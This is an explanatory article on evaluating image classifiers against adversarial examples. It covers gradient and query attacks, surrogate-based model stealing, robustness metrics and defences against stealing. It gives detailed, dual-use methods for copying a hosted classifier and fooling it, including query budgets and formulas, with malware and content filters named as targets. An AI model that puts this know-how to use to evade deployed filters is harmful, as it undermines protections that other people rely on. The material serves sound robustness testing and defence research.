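# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of black-box classifiers under model-stealing and surrogate attacks

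## What is an attack on a black-box classifier, and what does accuracy under attack measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Companies often offer such a program only through a web interface. The customer uploads a picture and receives a label, perhaps with confidence scores, but has no access to the program itself. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights learned in training. In 2013 researchers showed that a small, carefully chosen change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make these networks give the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is called an attack. In an attack on a black-box classifier, the attacker can at most send in pictures and read the answers.

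The weakness matters most where someone gains from a wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the examples of malware scanners, spam filters and filters for explicit images.

### Scores, labels and the budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers built to resist attack, defines a classifier as a function f that takes an input x and returns one score for each possible class. The label is the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (such as cats, ships and airplanes), with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

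An attacker free to change anything could replace a cat with a ship, and "ship" would then be the correct answer. Papers therefore limit the change to a perturbation budget, ε. In the most common version, no single number in the picture may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. RobustBench uses budgets from earlier papers, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Much larger budgets make no sense, because an attacker who may move every value by more than half the scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out.

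The choice of 8/255 is open to dispute. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this budget is unrealistically strong for such small images, because even simple detectors flag nearly all the images that AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, produces with it. Carlini and colleagues concede that a cap on pixel changes matches real attackers poorly, but defend it on the grounds that a classifier that fails under the cap will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems a fair reason to keep the budget for comparing classifiers, but a good score at 8/255 is then weak evidence of how a deployed system would fare.

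### How a gradient attack works

Training a network means adjusting its weights, θ, to lower a quantity called the loss, L, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low score. A gradient attack turns this around. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

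xₜ is the altered picture after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any number that has left the budget back to the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 8, the step size is 2, and a value that began at 100 is now 107. If the sign is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. In their hardest test on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran 20 steps with this step size and ε. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

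PGD needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. The attacker applies the chain rule backwards through the network, multiplying factors that include each layer's weights. A web interface that returns scores gives the attacker the output of the forward pass but none of these factors.

An attacker who receives scores can still estimate the gradient by changing each number in the picture slightly, one at a time, and querying the classifier after each change to see how the score moves. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes 3,073 queries per step, including one for the unaltered picture, and more than 61,000 for twenty steps. Later methods need far fewer queries. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, adds random coloured squares to the picture and keeps the ones that bring the classifier closer to an error. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) compiles results in which Square Attack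 averaged 73 queries per picture against one classifier of larger photographs, at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). If the interface returns only the label, a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the attacker has to search for the boundary between labels instead.

### What a black-box attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker has the whole system, including its architecture, weights and any defence, and can run PGD directly, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. A classifier that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, but Carlini and colleagues stress that the reverse does not hold. They also say that even a black-box test should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, following the old rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when its design is public.

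"Black-box" covers a wide range of situations. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Settings, from hardest to easiest for the attacker |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | none; allowed |
| Detail of the answer | label only; scores for the top k classes; scores for all classes |
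| Quality of auxiliary data | no overlap with the target's training data; partial overlap; same data or same source |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | too little to train a useful model; enough |

The first row shows whether the attacker can test pictures on the target before committing to one. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a stranger's scanner may get no trial runs. At the other extreme, the target may run in encrypted form on the attacker's own machine, which allows unlimited queries. Most paid interfaces fall in between, since queries cost money and sending too many looks suspicious.

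Auxiliary data are the pictures the attacker starts with. Their quality is how much they overlap with the target's training data, in the pictures or in the labels, and it can be very low. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), the attacker uses photographs of human faces to attack classifiers of bird species, and the method allows for collections as small as 1,000 pictures. Suya and colleagues set no fixed number for quantity, but suggest asking whether the data suffice to train a model whose accuracy is close enough to the target's. A publicly downloadable model carries some information from its own training data, so the survey classifies an attack that uses one by the quality of that data.

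The scheme has 24 combinations, because the level of detail in the classifier's answers matters only when the attacker can query it. In 2023 the survey listed no attacks for half of them. Only one attack was designed for interfaces that return the top few scores, although commercial services commonly work that way. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data from a somewhat different source, which the survey describes as perhaps the most relevant case in practice. A claim that a classifier withstands "black-box attacks" is therefore probably based on a few well-studied settings.

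Black-box attacks fall into three families. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a surrogate model and sends them to the target. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, for instance from training it to copy the target's answers. In a query attack, the attacker improves each example by repeatedly querying the target. A hybrid attack combines the two, using a surrogate to reduce the number of queries or using the target's answers to improve the surrogate.

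### From ten pictures to a percentage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after one specified attack has altered them. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change within the budget. The table below shows the results of two attacks, A and B, on ten test pictures at the same budget. The last column gives the results we would see if a tester could check every change within that budget.

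| Pictures | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger of A and B, picture by picture | Every change within ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3–4 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5–7 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
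| **Share right** | 90% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Picture 9 survives every allowed change, so it survives whichever one attack A makes. The same is true of every picture that counts towards robust accuracy, so accuracy under an attack that stays within the budget can't be lower than robust accuracy. It can easily be higher, because an attack can miss a change that would fool the classifier, as both attacks did with picture 8. Although a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, a failed one doesn't rule one out. Hence 50%, 40% and 20% are all upper bounds on the robust accuracy, which is 10%.

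The 20% column follows the advice in *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a report on software for such tests. Many papers list the accuracy under each attack and quote the lowest figure, here 40%. Goodfellow recommends choosing the most damaging attack for each picture and then averaging over the pictures, which gives a bound at least as tight. For example, if ten attacks each fooled the classifier on a different one of ten pictures, accuracy would be 90% under any single attack but zero when the most damaging attack is chosen for each picture.

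Exact robust accuracy is infeasible to compute for networks of practical size. At 8/255 most colour values can take 17 settings, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one CIFAR-10 picture, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for networks with a single layer. Mathematical certificates can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. In practice, testers run stronger attacks, and the measured accuracy falls. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical sequence for one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Its accuracy was 85.04% on clean images, 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under 20 steps of PGD, 47.51% under 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

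Papers routinely report the last kind of figure as "robust accuracy". *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) does so for the 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures are upper bounds on the models' true robust accuracy, probably much tighter than a single weak attack would give.

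Attack success rate causes more confusion because papers divide by different totals. Mahmood and Rathbun count only pictures the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so attack A above succeeds on 4 of 9, or 44%. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every picture whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct. By that definition attack A scores 40%, provided the wrong label on picture 10 stays the same. Subtracting either figure from 100 does not give the 50% accuracy under attack. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports a network with 84.22% clean accuracy and 49.43% accuracy under attack. The paper's attack success rate of 41.31% is the loss of 34.79 points divided by 84.22. Subtracting that rate from 100 gives 58.69%, over nine points above the network's accuracy under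 attack.

Success rates can also differ in what counts as a success. Mahmood and Rathbun compare Square Attack, which has a success rate of 92.2% against one well-known network, to another attack with a higher reported rate. Square Attack had to keep its changes to the input within a budget, while the other attack's rate was measured without that limit.

Goodfellow points out that the picture-by-picture method assumes an attacker who can try every attack and see which one works. A black-box attacker with a single submission per picture cannot do that, so the classifier in the table might do better than 20% against them. A company that worries only about outsiders may reasonably want to know its classifier's accuracy against them, whatever its robust accuracy. But one black-box attack gives only an upper bound on that figure too, since another outsider may have a better method or a better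 surrogate.

A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples shows how loose the bound can be. It scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under 20 steps of white-box PGD. They then attacked it without using its weights, by crafting examples on surrogates with 7 steps of PGD. The network still scored 86.0% when the surrogate had the same design but was trained on ordinary pictures. It scored 64.2% when the surrogate was trained the same way as the target. A tester who stopped at the first surrogate would have measured a drop of 1.3 points instead of 23.1.

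## How does an attacker build a surrogate of a model it can only query?

The attacker sends images to the target, records its outputs and trains a surrogate network on the resulting pairs. For a transfer attack, the attacker then uses FGSM or PGD on the surrogate to create altered images and submits them to the target, which often makes the same mistakes. Model-stealing methods differ mainly in which images the attacker sends and how many.

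### Starting from a hundred digits

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration against a remotely hosted network. Their attacker sees only labels and has none of the target's training data. The attack begins with a seed set of a hundred or so pictures and repeats three steps:

1. Send the new pictures to the target and record its labels.
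2. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled pictures.
3. Make one new picture from each picture in the set, and add the new ones to the set.

The third step uses the surrogate to choose the next queries:

x′ = x + λ · sign( ∇ₓ F_ỹ(x) )

Here ỹ is the target's label for x, and F_ỹ is the surrogate's score for that label. The formula resembles FGSM, but the attacker uses it to find an informative query. It moves every pixel by a small step λ (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that changes the surrogate's score fastest. The attacker then queries the target with x′ to learn whether the target's label actually changes there. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying with random noise, but could not train useful surrogates that way.

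For their main test, the researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers. They could only query the resulting network, which was 94.97% accurate. They built one surrogate from a seed set of 150 MNIST digits that the target had not seen in training, and another from 100 digits they drew themselves with a laptop trackpad. The surrogates were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, which is low for digits, but FGSM examples crafted on them fooled the target 84.24% and 78.72% of the time. The team also trained classifiers through Amazon's and Google's services. Adversarial examples from simpler surrogates, built with 800 queries, produced error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on these classifiers. These rates count every wrong label among all 10,000 test digits, so here subtracting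 them from 100% gives accuracy under attack. The accuracy of Amazon's classifier fell from 92.17% on clean digits to 3.81%.

But these rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The budget here was 0.3, or about 77 steps on the 0–255 scale, and a black-and-white digit can still be readable after a change that large. Success also rose steeply with the budget. Examples from one surrogate fooled the researchers' own target 22.35% of the time at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network.

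One of their tests of a defence shows why surrogates matter for evaluating robustness. They trained a target on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. FGSM examples made with the target's own weights fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those made with a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. An attacker with the weights could also build a surrogate, so having less access cannot be an advantage. The defence had left the target with gradients that misled a one-step attack, a problem called gradient masking, and the surrogate did not share those gradients. When they trained the target at a budget of 0.3, the surrogate's success rate dropped to 1.31%.

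Doubling the set every round quickly increases the number of queries. After three rounds, Papernot and colleagues therefore extended only 400 randomly chosen pictures per round. They also used a step λ that periodically changes sign. Together, these changes cut the queries for six rounds from 6,400 to 2,000, while the error rate of Amazon's classifier under the attack fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%.

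### Borrowing other people's pictures

Small steps around a few seeds explore little of the input space. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this kind of attack has worked only on small datasets. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) instead queried the target with a large public collection of photographs, regardless of what they showed. Their targets included classifiers of 200 bird species, indoor scenes and eye disease, and one source of queries was ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. The bird classifier shared about 1% of its classes with ImageNet, and the eye-disease classifier shared none.

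The attacker records the target's probability pₖ for each class k and trains the surrogate to produce similar probabilities qₖ by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ pₖ log qₖ. If the target classifies bird species, a photograph of a sofa has no correct label, but the target still assigns a probability to each species, and the surrogate can learn from these probabilities. The attacker can choose photographs at random or adaptively. An adaptive attacker favours categories of photograph for which the target's predictions are confident, include classes rarely returned so far, or still differ from the surrogate's. Orekondy and colleagues made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image service for as little as $30.

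*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examines the attack and points out that it makes two assumptions that help the attacker: the target returns its full list of probabilities, and the surrogate starts from a publicly available pretrained network.

How much the choice of borrowed images matters depends on the task. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used three different image collections to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The surrogate reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same larger pool of web photographs. It reached at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. A classifier of the house numbers themselves (the SVHN dataset) was far easier to copy, and even random noise produced a surrogate with over 84% accuracy. Noise had failed for Papernot,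 perhaps because this attacker saw probabilities and Papernot's saw only labels.

### Making the pictures

An attacker without suitable pictures can generate them, usually with a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Researchers call these attacks "data-free" because they use none of the target's training data, although some use other pictures. Defenders can use the same techniques to copy a classifier whose weights they don't have.

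Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, first train a generator on borrowed pictures and then search for inputs to it that the target labels with high confidence. The search imitates evolution. To find a picture for, say, the class "ship", the attacker:

1. draws 30 random lists of numbers, generates a picture from each and queries the target with all 30;
2. scores each list by the squared difference between the target's probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for "ship" and 0 for everything else;
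3. keeps the best ten lists, fills the other 20 places with copies of them and adds random noise to the copies;
4. repeats this up to ten times, or stops once the best score falls below 0.02.

The attacker adds the winning picture and the target's probabilities for it to the surrogate's training set. The pictures need not look to a person like the class the target assigns them. In one test, the target was a classifier of monkey species and the generator was trained on cats and dogs. The search for a squirrel monkey produced a picture of a cat among leaves and branches, which the target classified as a squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. Another search turned a dog's snout into a red patch that passed for the red face of a bald uakari.

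The search helps most when the borrowed pictures come from few classes. Bărbălău and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier of 82.5% accuracy with pictures from 90, 40, 10 or 6 classes of CIFAR-100. In that order, Knockoff Nets produced surrogates with 74.5%, 65.7%, 46.6% and 36.4% accuracy, and Black-Box Ripper produced surrogates with 79.0%, 76.5%, 77.9% and 69.9%. Bărbălău and colleagues aimed to maximise accuracy regardless of the number of queries and report no total, but their settings imply up to 230 queries for each training picture (30 at the start and 20 in each of ten rounds).

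#### A game between generator and surrogate

Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), the method of Truong and colleagues, needs no borrowed pictures at all. The attacker trains a generator G and a surrogate S at the same time, with opposite goals:

min over S, max over G: the average over random z of Σᵢ | vᵢ(G(z)) − sᵢ(G(z)) |

z is the list of random numbers and G(z) the picture made from it. vᵢ and sᵢ are the target's and the surrogate's logits for class i, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The sum measures how far the two models disagree about the picture. Training pushes the generator towards pictures with large disagreement and the surrogate towards agreement, so the queries keep moving to wherever the copy is still bad.

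Most interfaces return probabilities rather than logits, but the attacker can recover the logits almost exactly. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. The logits of the networks tested average almost zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Their logarithms are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143, with a mean of −2.143, and subtracting the mean returns 2, 0 and −2. Without this correction, the CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 73.2% accuracy instead of 88.1%. Replacing the sum of differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of disagreement between probabilities, gave 76.7%, probably because its gradients shrink as the surrogate gets close to the target.

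Training the surrogate requires only its own gradients. Training the generator is harder, because the disagreement also depends on how the target reacts to a change in the picture. DFME estimates this from queries by the method of forward differences. The attacker picks a random direction u, moves the picture a tiny step δ along it, queries the target again and computes

estimated gradient = d · [ L(x + δu) − L(x) ] / δ · u

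where L is the disagreement and d the number of values in the picture. The attacker can average over m random directions, at a cost of m + 1 queries, and then applies the chain rule through the generator, whose weights are at hand.

Truong and colleagues estimated the gradient from a single direction. This estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, but it never points downhill, which is enough over many updates. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the surrogate never got past 20% accuracy. Using more directions improved the estimate but required more queries overall. To reach 85% accuracy, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. With one direction, each generator update uses two queries per picture and the five accompanying surrogate updates use one each, so 71% of the queries train the surrogate directly.

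DFME used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, and the copy reached 88.1%. With 30 million queries, it reached 89.9%. For SVHN, 2 million queries produced a copy with 95.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 96.2%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 20 million queries amount to 400 per image. The full attack takes even more queries, because these counts leave out the runs needed to tune its settings, and preliminary tests suggested that the result is sensitive to those settings.

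#### When the target returns only a label

Forward differences break down if the target returns only its top label. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, get around this by using the surrogate's gradients in place of the target's. Their method, DFMS-HL, starts from a generator trained on borrowed photographs or on computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses. It then alternates between training the surrogate on the target's labels and training the generator for two things. One is resemblance to the starting pictures, as judged by an additional network trained to tell the two apart. The other is an even spread over the classes, for which the attacker minimises

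Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

where αⱼ is the surrogate's average probability for class j over a batch of generated pictures. With ten classes, this equals 0 if every picture falls confidently into one class and −2.30 if the classes are perfectly balanced. Without the term, the generator produced hardly any pictures of some classes, and the surrogate lost about six percentage points of accuracy.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. The 82.5% targets are AlexNets, an older design, and the others are more modern ResNets.

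| Method | Starting pictures | Answers used | Queries | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | probabilities | no limit | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | probabilities | no limit | 82.5% | 76.5% |
| DFMS-HL | 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | label | 8 million | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| DFME | none | probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
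| DFMS-HL | drawn shapes | label | 8 million | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| DFMS-HL | 40 classes of CIFAR-100 | label | 8 million | 95.6% | 92.1% |

Hiding the probabilities lowers the surrogate's accuracy only slightly. Against the AlexNet, DFMS-HL came within half a percentage point of Black-Box Ripper. The results with CIFAR-100 somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve, since its photographs come from the same pool as CIFAR-10's. Tasks with more classes are also harder. When Sanyal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-100 classifier with 78.52% accuracy, the surrogate reached only 43.56% starting from drawn shapes and 72.83% starting from CIFAR-10 photographs.

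Attackers now need fewer queries to build a surrogate than they once did. Sanyal and colleagues report that an earlier label-only method used 4 billion queries and reached 50.18% on CIFAR-10. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) trains two surrogates, and trains a generator to produce images on which they disagree. At least one surrogate must differ from the target on such an image, and the attacker can compute the generator's gradient exactly without querying the target. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes DisGUIDE, which also uses disagreement between surrogates and reuses old queries, and IDEAL, which is designed for small query budgets and sends only the generated images that the surrogate labels most confidently.

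Whether a surrogate justifies millions of queries depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, averaged 73 queries per picture in the test mentioned earlier. At that rate, DFME's 20 million queries would be enough to attack about 270,000 pictures directly, while Papernot's 6,400 would be enough for fewer than 90. The comparison is rough because the tests used different pictures and budgets. Still, data-free stealing looks inefficient for an attacker with a handful of pictures, unless the target would detect repeated queries with nearly identical inputs or allows only one try per picture.

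### Is an accurate copy a good one?

Most of these papers judge a surrogate by its clean accuracy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from fidelity, the share of pictures on which surrogate and target give the same label, right or wrong. Suppose the target and the surrogate each mislabel 10% of the pictures, and no picture is mislabeled by both. Each has 90% accuracy, but fidelity is only 80%. Someone who wants a free classifier should prefer accuracy, but fidelity is more useful for studying the target's mistakes. From the accuracies of DFME's CIFAR-10 surrogate (88.1%) and its target (95.5%), we can conclude only that fidelity on the test pictures was between 83.6% and 92.6%.

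The strictest standard is functional equivalence, meaning the surrogate gives the same output as the target for every possible input. Such a surrogate would have the target's gradients, so attacking it would be as good as a white-box attack on the target. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for two-layer networks by recovering the weights directly. They also proved that, for any k, some two-layer networks 3k units wide take on the order of pᵏ queries to copy exactly, where p is the number of values a pixel can take. With 256 values and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries, too many to be feasible. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs tends not to agree with it fully, even in good conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and training settings, and fidelity peaked at 93.4%.

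High fidelity on ordinary pictures doesn't guarantee that a transfer attack will work, though Jagielski and colleagues argue, plausibly, that higher fidelity makes one more effective. Suppose each picture is just two numbers that are always equal in real data, either both 0.3 or both 0.7. The target labels a picture "ship" if the first number is above 0.5, and the surrogate does so if the second one is. They agree on every real picture, so fidelity is 100%. But the surrogate's gradient involves only the second number, so an attack on the surrogate with a budget of 0.3 turns (0.3, 0.3) into (0.3, 0.6), which changes the surrogate's label but not the target's. In a CIFAR-10 picture, many of the numbers are closely related to their neighbours, so there are many ways for two models to agree on the pictures but differ in their gradients. Jagielski and colleagues also say that an attacker who wants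 adversarial examples should care about agreement on altered pictures.

The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate surrogates produce examples that transfer better. In a test on traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. They concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated. But across their own nine surrogate designs for digits, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of about 0.88 (0.81 without the surrogate that copied the target's design). Nine networks on one easy task are weak evidence, but the paper doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. It suggests that a mediocre surrogate can be good enough, and that a surrogate's accuracy doesn't show how well its examples will transfer.

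Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, show how much fidelity can leave undetermined about a surrogate. They start from the premise that a finite set of answers never determines a single surrogate. For each task, they stole one surrogate, using Knockoff Nets and then a second method, and made thousands of variants of it by dropout, which randomly switches off a small share of the network's units. They then measured how much the variants differed.

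On chest X-rays, fidelity to the target stayed close to 96% at every dropout rate from 1% to 10%. But at least one variant of the Knockoff Nets surrogate gave a different diagnosis from the reference model for 30% of the X-rays at the lowest rate and 72% at the highest. These percentages are high because an X-ray counts if even one of 5,000 variants disagrees. No single variant disagreed with the reference on more than 4.35% of the X-rays. In a task that predicts income from census data, the corresponding figure was 8–10% at low dropout rates. The variants for that task also differed in fairness, for instance in how often they correctly predicted a high income for white and for Black people.

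The study offers at most suggestive evidence about transfer attacks. All the variants come from one surrogate, so they may differ less than independently stolen surrogates would, and Baltz and colleagues say they did not test adversarial transferability. They do show that surrogates with equal fidelity can behave differently on individual inputs, which matters because attacks work on individual inputs. The result of testing a target with a single surrogate therefore probably depends partly on which surrogate is used.

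### What the target's owner can do

If the model's owner caps queries at 10,000 a day, DFME's 20 million queries would take about five and a half years and DFMS-HL's 8 million over two years, but Papernot's attack on digits would finish within a day. The 2023 paper on efficient defences reports that Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, while methods that train a generator from scratch need millions. A cap therefore mostly stops attackers who have no pictures of their own. Even they can get around it by spreading the queries over many accounts, as Papernot and colleagues point out, and a cap does not protect a model that runs on the customer's device.

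A defender can also return less information. Orekondy and colleagues consider rounding the probabilities or returning only the largest ones. This would probably hurt DFME badly, because it estimates gradients from tiny differences between two answers. Returning only the label disables both DFME and Black-Box Ripper as designed, but it does not stop DFMS-HL or Papernot's method, which use only the label. Distorting the probabilities while keeping the top label does not stop them either.

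Some defences go further and give misleading answers only to unusual inputs, assuming that attackers send stranger pictures than customers do. Sanyal and colleagues report that such defences can make the service worse for honest users, and that attackers can defeat them by adapting their queries. They also cite theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and others, which concludes that stealing is inevitable for any reasonably accurate model, even if it returns only labels and randomises some of them. That result assumes enough queries, so a defence may still be worthwhile if it makes the attack impractical. Bărbălău and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious patterns of queries. An evolutionary search should be one of the easier patterns to spot because it sends bursts of similar pictures.

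Defences against stealing usually aim to protect the owner's investment, and one that succeeds may still fail to prevent transfer attacks. *D-ADD* (2025), which presents an add-on defence, considers thieves who want a cheap working copy. It notes that surrogates built for adversarial examples are much less accurate than such copies, because they are meant to approximate the boundaries between the target's labels. Cutting a thief's copy from 90% accuracy to 67% would ruin its commercial value, but Papernot's trackpad surrogate also had 67% accuracy, and its examples fooled the target almost four times out of five. To claim protection against transfer attacks, a defender would have to craft examples on the degraded copy and measure the target's accuracy on them.

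## Why do adversarial examples made on a surrogate fool the target?

An attack made on a surrogate also works on the target when the two models respond similarly to small changes in the input. In the two-number example above, each model depended on a different number, so their gradients were at right angles and the attack failed. Real networks are usually more alike than that, and the angle between their gradients measures how similarly they respond to small changes.

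### The angle between two gradients

Let L_T be the target's loss and g_T its gradient at the picture x. If the attacker adds a small change δ, the loss becomes

L_T(x + δ) ≈ L_T(x) + g_T · δ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The approximation is "first-order" because it treats the loss as a straight slope around x. A transfer attacker doesn't know g_T and steps along the surrogate's gradient g_S instead. For a step of length r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes),

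rise in the target's loss ≈ r · ‖g_T‖ · cos φ, with cos φ = (g_T · g_S) / (‖g_T‖ · ‖g_S‖)

‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, and φ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A white-box attacker steps along the target's gradient, g_T, so the cosine is 1 and no other step of the same length raises the loss more. The transfer attacker therefore gets a fraction cos φ of the white-box attacker's gain. If cos φ is zero, the transfer attacker gains nothing, and if it is negative, the target's loss falls.

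Suppose an image has only four numbers, and the loss gradients are g_T = (4, 2, −1, 2) for the target and g_S = (2, 4, 2, 1) for the surrogate. Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is 8 + 8 − 2 + 2 = 16, so the cosine of the angle between them is 16/25 = 0.64. A step of length 0.1 raises the target's loss by 0.50 along the target's own gradient and by 0.32 along the surrogate's.

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, which changes the calculation slightly. With ε = 0.05, a step along the target's own signs raises its loss by 0.05 × (4 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.45. The surrogate's signs are all positive, so a step along them raises the target's loss by 0.05 × (4 + 2 − 1 + 2) = 0.35. The difference comes entirely from the third number, where the signs disagree, and it is small because the target is not very sensitive to that number.

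The cosine between real networks can be tiny. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports averages of 0.185 between surrogates and 0.024 between surrogates and targets for a standard attack. At 0.024, the attacker needs a step about 42 times as long as a white-box attacker's to raise the loss by the same amount. A cosine of 0.024 is still much better than chance, since two random directions in a 224 × 224 pixel image typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.003.

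Such weak alignment can be enough because ordinary networks are easy to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, fooled an undefended network on all 500 test photographs with ten steps of white-box PGD at 4/255. An attack with that budget can succeed even if much of each step does not raise the target's loss. Wang et al. also found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks (those trained on adversarial examples) are much more concentrated around zero. For such a target ‖g_T‖ is smaller, so the same cosine produces a smaller rise in loss.

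Transfer is not symmetric, even though the cosine similarity between two models' gradients is. *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) reports, from tests with a ResNet and a MobileNet, that an attack's success from model A to model B does not help predict its success from B to A. The difference may come partly from the targets, since one may have a steeper loss or be closer to misclassifying the input. It may also come partly from the surrogates, because a gradient computed at x can be a poor approximation of the gradient a few steps away.

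### Why two networks have similar gradients

The formula doesn't explain why separately trained networks are aligned at all. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer. One of the best known, from 2019, attributes it to non-robust features, which are patterns in a picture that people can't perceive but that correlate with the label. For example, a faint texture might be slightly more common in photographs of ships. Because these patterns are in the data, two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same ones. A small change to a picture can erase or imitate a faint pattern, and both networks then make the same mistake.

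Adversarial examples may also transfer because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, the places where a model's label changes. A change to the input that crosses the surrogate's boundary therefore often crosses the target's. This explanation is compatible with the one based on gradients, but it also covers changes too large for a straight-line approximation of the model. A related theory holds that a model's adversarial examples fill large connected regions, which partly overlap with those of other models.

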